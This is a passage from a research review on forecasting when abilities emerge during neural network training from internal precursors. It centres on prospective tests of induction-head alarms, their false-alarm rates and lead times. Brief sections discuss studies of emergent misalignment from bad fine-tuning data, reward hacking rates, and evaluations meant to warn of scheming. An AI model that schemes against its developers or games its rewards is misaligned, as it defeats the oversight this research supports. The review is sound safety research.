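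The forecast is for a model roughly seven times as large, but it needs the same programming problems, a known loophole and sample answers taken from the larger model before it is trained. The evaluation also treats runs in which cheating never takes over as if it took over at the last step, so the error figure does not measure how well the simulator identifies safe plans.

None of these studies provides a map of internal transitions for dispositions. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples and measured an internal feature, but only in GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues added bad examples to ordinary training data at 10%, 25% and 50%. In their sycophancy series, bad behaviour became only slightly more common as the share rose, and they reported no threshold. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects caused more misalignment than the separate effects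 would suggest, so a map may need a separate axis for the variety of bad data.

Some boundaries may also be irregular. In Abahana's experiments, reward hacking occurred in 14.5% of cases with no penalty for drifting from the original model, 0.8% with moderate penalties and 9.4% with the strongest. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether the increase under the strongest penalty is real or due to chance.

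*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists tracking internal and behavioural changes together throughout fine-tuning as a next step. To produce a map, researchers would have to do this in several sizes of one model family, with the same mixtures of good and bad data and several seeds for each. They could then check whether model size predicts the share of bad data at which a persona feature rises and the share at which behaviour changes.

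## Forecasts fixed before the outcome was known

Most evidence for internal warning signals comes from finished training runs. Researchers knew when a behaviour had changed and searched earlier checkpoints for something that changed first. This is much easier than forecasting during a run, when no one knows whether the behaviour will appear at all. With enough measurements to choose from, some will change first by luck, and researchers can also use hindsight to choose the threshold and the amount of smoothing.

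Ecologists face the same problem when they look for warnings of sudden collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations under constant conditions and picked out 266 that died out by chance. Many showed larger and more persistent fluctuations shortly before they died out. Conditions had not changed, yet ecologists read such fluctuations as signs that worsening conditions are pushing a population towards a tipping point. Anyone who studied only the collapsed populations would have counted the fluctuations as successful warnings. Experiments with many replicates avoid this mistake because they include the populations that survive. According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, most work in ecology is still retrospective, and only prospective tests can establish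 false-alarm rates and practical lead times.

Nearly all the evidence from neural networks is also retrospective, so Barez and colleagues conclude that warning signals need prospective tests before anyone relies on them. They say researchers have posed the forecasting problem most explicitly for memorisation. Biderman and colleagues (2023) proposed methods for predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage, using smaller models or the early part of the same training run. The emergence law from fine-tuning also produced a forecast about programming problems, but nobody has checked it. The most thorough prospective test of an internal precursor so far is Howe's.

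### Thirty runs with different seeds

Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which each token affects which token is likely to come next, and some passages repeat at varying distances. If the distance were fixed, a network could copy from a fixed position without forming an induction head.

The event to forecast was a network gaining the ability to copy. A network counted as able to copy once repetition multiplied the probability of the correct token by about 7.4 (an advantage of 2 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss) at two consecutive measurements. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attention to the preceding token.

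All 30 networks learned to copy, and the alarm went off before each one did. The table compares the alarm with two other signals. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a signal ranked the runs in exactly the order in which they learned to copy.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
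| Slight improvement in copying before the jump | −0.03 | – |

Howe chose the best threshold for the loss rule in hindsight, yet the rule's signal still came 25 steps too late in at least one run. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone. They tie on that measure, which Howe reports as a failed prediction. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues, based on batch size and context length, cannot rank these runs because it gives the same date for every seed.

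Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by adding 975 steps to its time, and used 15 of the runs to set the margin of error. The method, conformal prediction, uses a margin that would have covered the required share of past errors. With 15 runs, a 90% margin has to be about as large as the worst error among them. The resulting intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 of the other runs.

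Those runs were not a blind test, so Howe stopped adjusting the rule before testing it again. Under the final rule, the event should come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule went into a public code repository before the new training runs began, and Howe scored it once. The first test used wider networks and less repetitive text, and all 10 events fell inside the interval. The second used a new artificial language, and 9 of 10 did. Nobody outside the project held a copy of the predictions, so readers have to trust the repository's time stamps.

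### False alarms in a language built to cause them

Howe measured false alarms on 15 blocked runs, in which copying could not develop. Ten used text without repetition, and five used a model with a single layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them, or in six more blocked runs that accompanied the two blind tests.

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms. Without repetition it didn't form, because the best possible prediction of the next token in this language required only the current one. The head was useful only for copying, so its appearance was a reliable sign that copying would follow.

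Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, so that a previous-token head improves predictions even if nothing repeats. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs on this language, between steps 650 and 4,400, a failure Howe had predicted.

Howe's fix, also specified beforehand, was to require both the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same measurement. Either signal could be misleading on its own, but together they caused no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the model did learn to copy, the combined signal ranked the event times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

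Ordinary text is probably closer to this second language, since the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone. A previous-token head in a real language model is therefore weak evidence that induction will follow. The repaired alarm also depends partly on behaviour. It warns before copying becomes strong, but only once copying has begun to improve.

### From a fixed lead to a ratio

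The fixed lead of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed how fast the networks learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Both gaps were more than 2,000 steps, far outside the interval of 825 to 1,125. The rule had passed its first two blind tests because the changes in those tests happened to leave the speed of learning about the same.

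Howe then looked for a pattern across 80 runs covering both kinds of language and all the training settings. The alarm typically came after 84% of the steps needed for copying to appear, so copying appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. The ratio should be stable if a lower learning rate slows every stage of learning by a similar factor, but nobody knows why it has this value or whether it holds for other abilities.

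Because this pattern came from finished runs, Howe fixed it as a new rule, then tested it at a learning rate not used before. Under the rule, the event should occur at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. All five events fell within that range, with ratios from 1.16 to 1.23.

The new rule is more robust but much less precise. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the rules give these forecasts:

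| Rule | Forecast for the event | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lead | Steps 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 steps |
| Ratio | Steps 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 steps |

The range of ratios was also easy to hit, since it runs from the lowest to the highest value among the 80 earlier runs. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. It is more encouraging that the five new ratios were close together, and they might also have fallen within a narrower range.

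### How much the forecasts add

In the original 30 runs, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Someone who knew this range could have guessed step 6,525 for every new seed and never been wrong by more than 875 steps, or about 15%. The alarm with a fixed lead does better, narrowing the range from 1,750 steps to 300, while the ratio rule narrows it only to about 1,400 at these settings. The ratio rule is mainly useful for settings at which nobody has trained a network before, because there is no earlier range to guess from. Howe had required the step of the latest event to be at least 1.3 times that of the earliest, and the runs only just met this condition, at 1.31.

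Howe reports that the properly constructed alarm raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 9%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 33 runs, so the data do not rule out a rate that high. For the ten runs in the harder language alone, the same calculation gives a rate of 26%.

Even these limits apply only to new runs of the same kinds. Before the harder language was tested, the single-signal alarm had raised no false alarms in 21 blocked runs, which would have suggested a false-alarm rate of at most 13%. In the harder language the rate was 100%, a problem that more runs of the old kind would not have revealed.

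All these forecasts also relied on signals from the same training run they made predictions about. One blind test used a network 25% wider than the original, but the forecast still relied on an alarm from the wider network. A developer would learn that copying was about to appear in a model already in training, but not whether a larger model would be able to copy.

### Alarms that fail when the training recipe changes

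Howe developed the scoring method on 466 grokking runs, in which networks learned to do clock arithmetic or recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, changes to training moved the point of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100. Howe's *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes one such change, an extra term in the loss that pulls together the network's representations of chosen groups of sums. When each group contained sums with the same answer, 22 of 30 networks generalised within 50,000 passes through the data, compared with none of 20 when the groups were random. Another change, holding the overall size of the weights low, made networks generalise a median of 8.6 times faster.

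On the digit task, an alarm that combined several signals worked well as long as the training recipe stayed the same. Its median lead was 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, and it gave no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. In new runs with predictions fixed beforehand, the lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then tuned alarms on ordinary runs and applied them to runs with a changed recipe. An alarm that used only the overall size of the weights no longer gave any advance warning. The changed recipes let networks generalise at weight sizes where ordinary networks never do, so the old threshold no longer applied. The combined alarm failed too, because it used weight size to screen out false alarms. A direct measure of the structure needed for the task still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms.

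Howe partly solved this with knowledge of the mechanism, combining the structural measure with the range of weight sizes at which earlier experiments had shown that generalisation was possible. The resulting alarm gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed recipes and missed no events. But thresholds fitted to either task did not work on the other. On arithmetic, no alarm could keep false alarms below 5%, because some blocked networks showed more signs of progress than successful ones did before they generalised.

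Another measure, which needed no information about the correct answers, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. Without a confirmation test, it would have looked like the best alarm in the project. Howe fixed predictions for that test, and the measure failed it by raising false alarms in new blocked runs. It had mostly been detecting which runs had a changed recipe.

Developers of large models change their data, optimiser settings and architecture from one model to the next. An alarm tuned on one model may therefore fail on the next, even if it had a low false-alarm rate on the old recipe.

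### What public checkpoints can add

Howe also looked for the precursor in language models that others had trained. In five series of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token head had a score of 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when repetition gave almost no advantage. At the next checkpoint examined, the advantage was 9.7 nats. The previous-token head also appeared before the copying ability in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One OLMo-2 model had the head but no copying ability at 1 billion tokens, and had both at 21 billion.

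These results show that the order is not limited to small networks and artificial languages. They show little about lead time, because the ability could have appeared at any point between checkpoints. All five Pythia series also acquired it at the same checkpoint, so there was no variation in timing to predict.

The extra seeds in *PolyPythias* could supply that variation, but the collection has no checkpoints from when the change occurs. It does include a different attempt at a forecast. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters ended with unusually poor scores. A statistical model that divides training into phases showed that these runs had left the normal sequence of phases long before their scores fell. Versions fitted to smaller models could also identify these runs. But predictions of final performance became reliable only when they used data from the first 120,000 of 143,000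 steps, too late to avoid much training. The regression behind these predictions also used counts of five phases to explain only ten runs, so its close fit is weak evidence.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also exaggerate a lead. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured how many directions each attention head's output varied in. For the strongest induction head in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this number rose from about 3 to 27 by 0.54 billion training tokens. The head first passed a test for induction at 6.3 billion, which Xu describes as a twelvefold lead. But the previous checkpoint was at 1.07 billion, so the head could have started passing at any point between the two. Xu also checked the model separately at 2.1 billion tokens and found that at least one head already passed. If it was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold. The measure also rises in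 heads that take on other functions, so it indicates that a head is specialising but not what it will do.

Xu also found that the heads carrying out induction change during training. In each of three models, of all the heads that were either among the first to pass the test or passed it at the end of training, only about a third did both. Monitoring a fixed set of heads could therefore suggest that the ability had disappeared when other heads had taken it over.

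Later abilities may also emerge in the same order across model sizes but at different points in training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how OLMo-2 models learn to use labels in a prompt. The models first learned to copy a repeated label, then to withhold a label when none had repeated. The 1-billion-parameter model learned to withhold labels somewhere between 315 and 839 billion training tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter model was mostly doing so by 42 billion. Using the smaller model's timing to predict the larger model's would have given a token count at least seven times too high. These figures come from only 30 prompts per condition.

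### What a frontier developer would need

To use this method on a leading model, a developer would first need a known precursor for the ability in question. Howe could rely on years of research into induction heads, but most abilities that worry developers have no comparable body of research.

Forecasting from behavioural tests is also difficult. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examined tests meant to give early warning of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers or users. The tests measured skills that scheming seems to require, such as reasoning about oneself and about what others know. Across 22 models, they predicted scores on later tests of scheming only weakly to moderately, and the hardest versions were uninformative or misleading. Apollo Research considers such tests too unreliable for high-stakes decisions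 and recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly where possible.

The developer would also need comparison runs without the ability, which are possible at a realistic size. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters that O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained on text filtered to remove material related to biological hazards. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, so an alarm for it in such a run would be false. But showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% would take 59 such runs with no alarms. Some of them would have to resemble the case of Howe's harder language, where the precursor forms for another reason.

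Finally, the developer would need several seeds to measure how much the gap between alarm and event varies. A company that trains only one very large model would have to measure this on smaller models and apply the ratio to the large run. That would work if the ratio stays the same as models grow, which Howe has not tested beyond the 25% increase in width. Researchers could test it with fairly little compute by training several seeds at each of several sizes, saving checkpoints often around the transition, and fixing the forecast for the largest size before training any models of that size.
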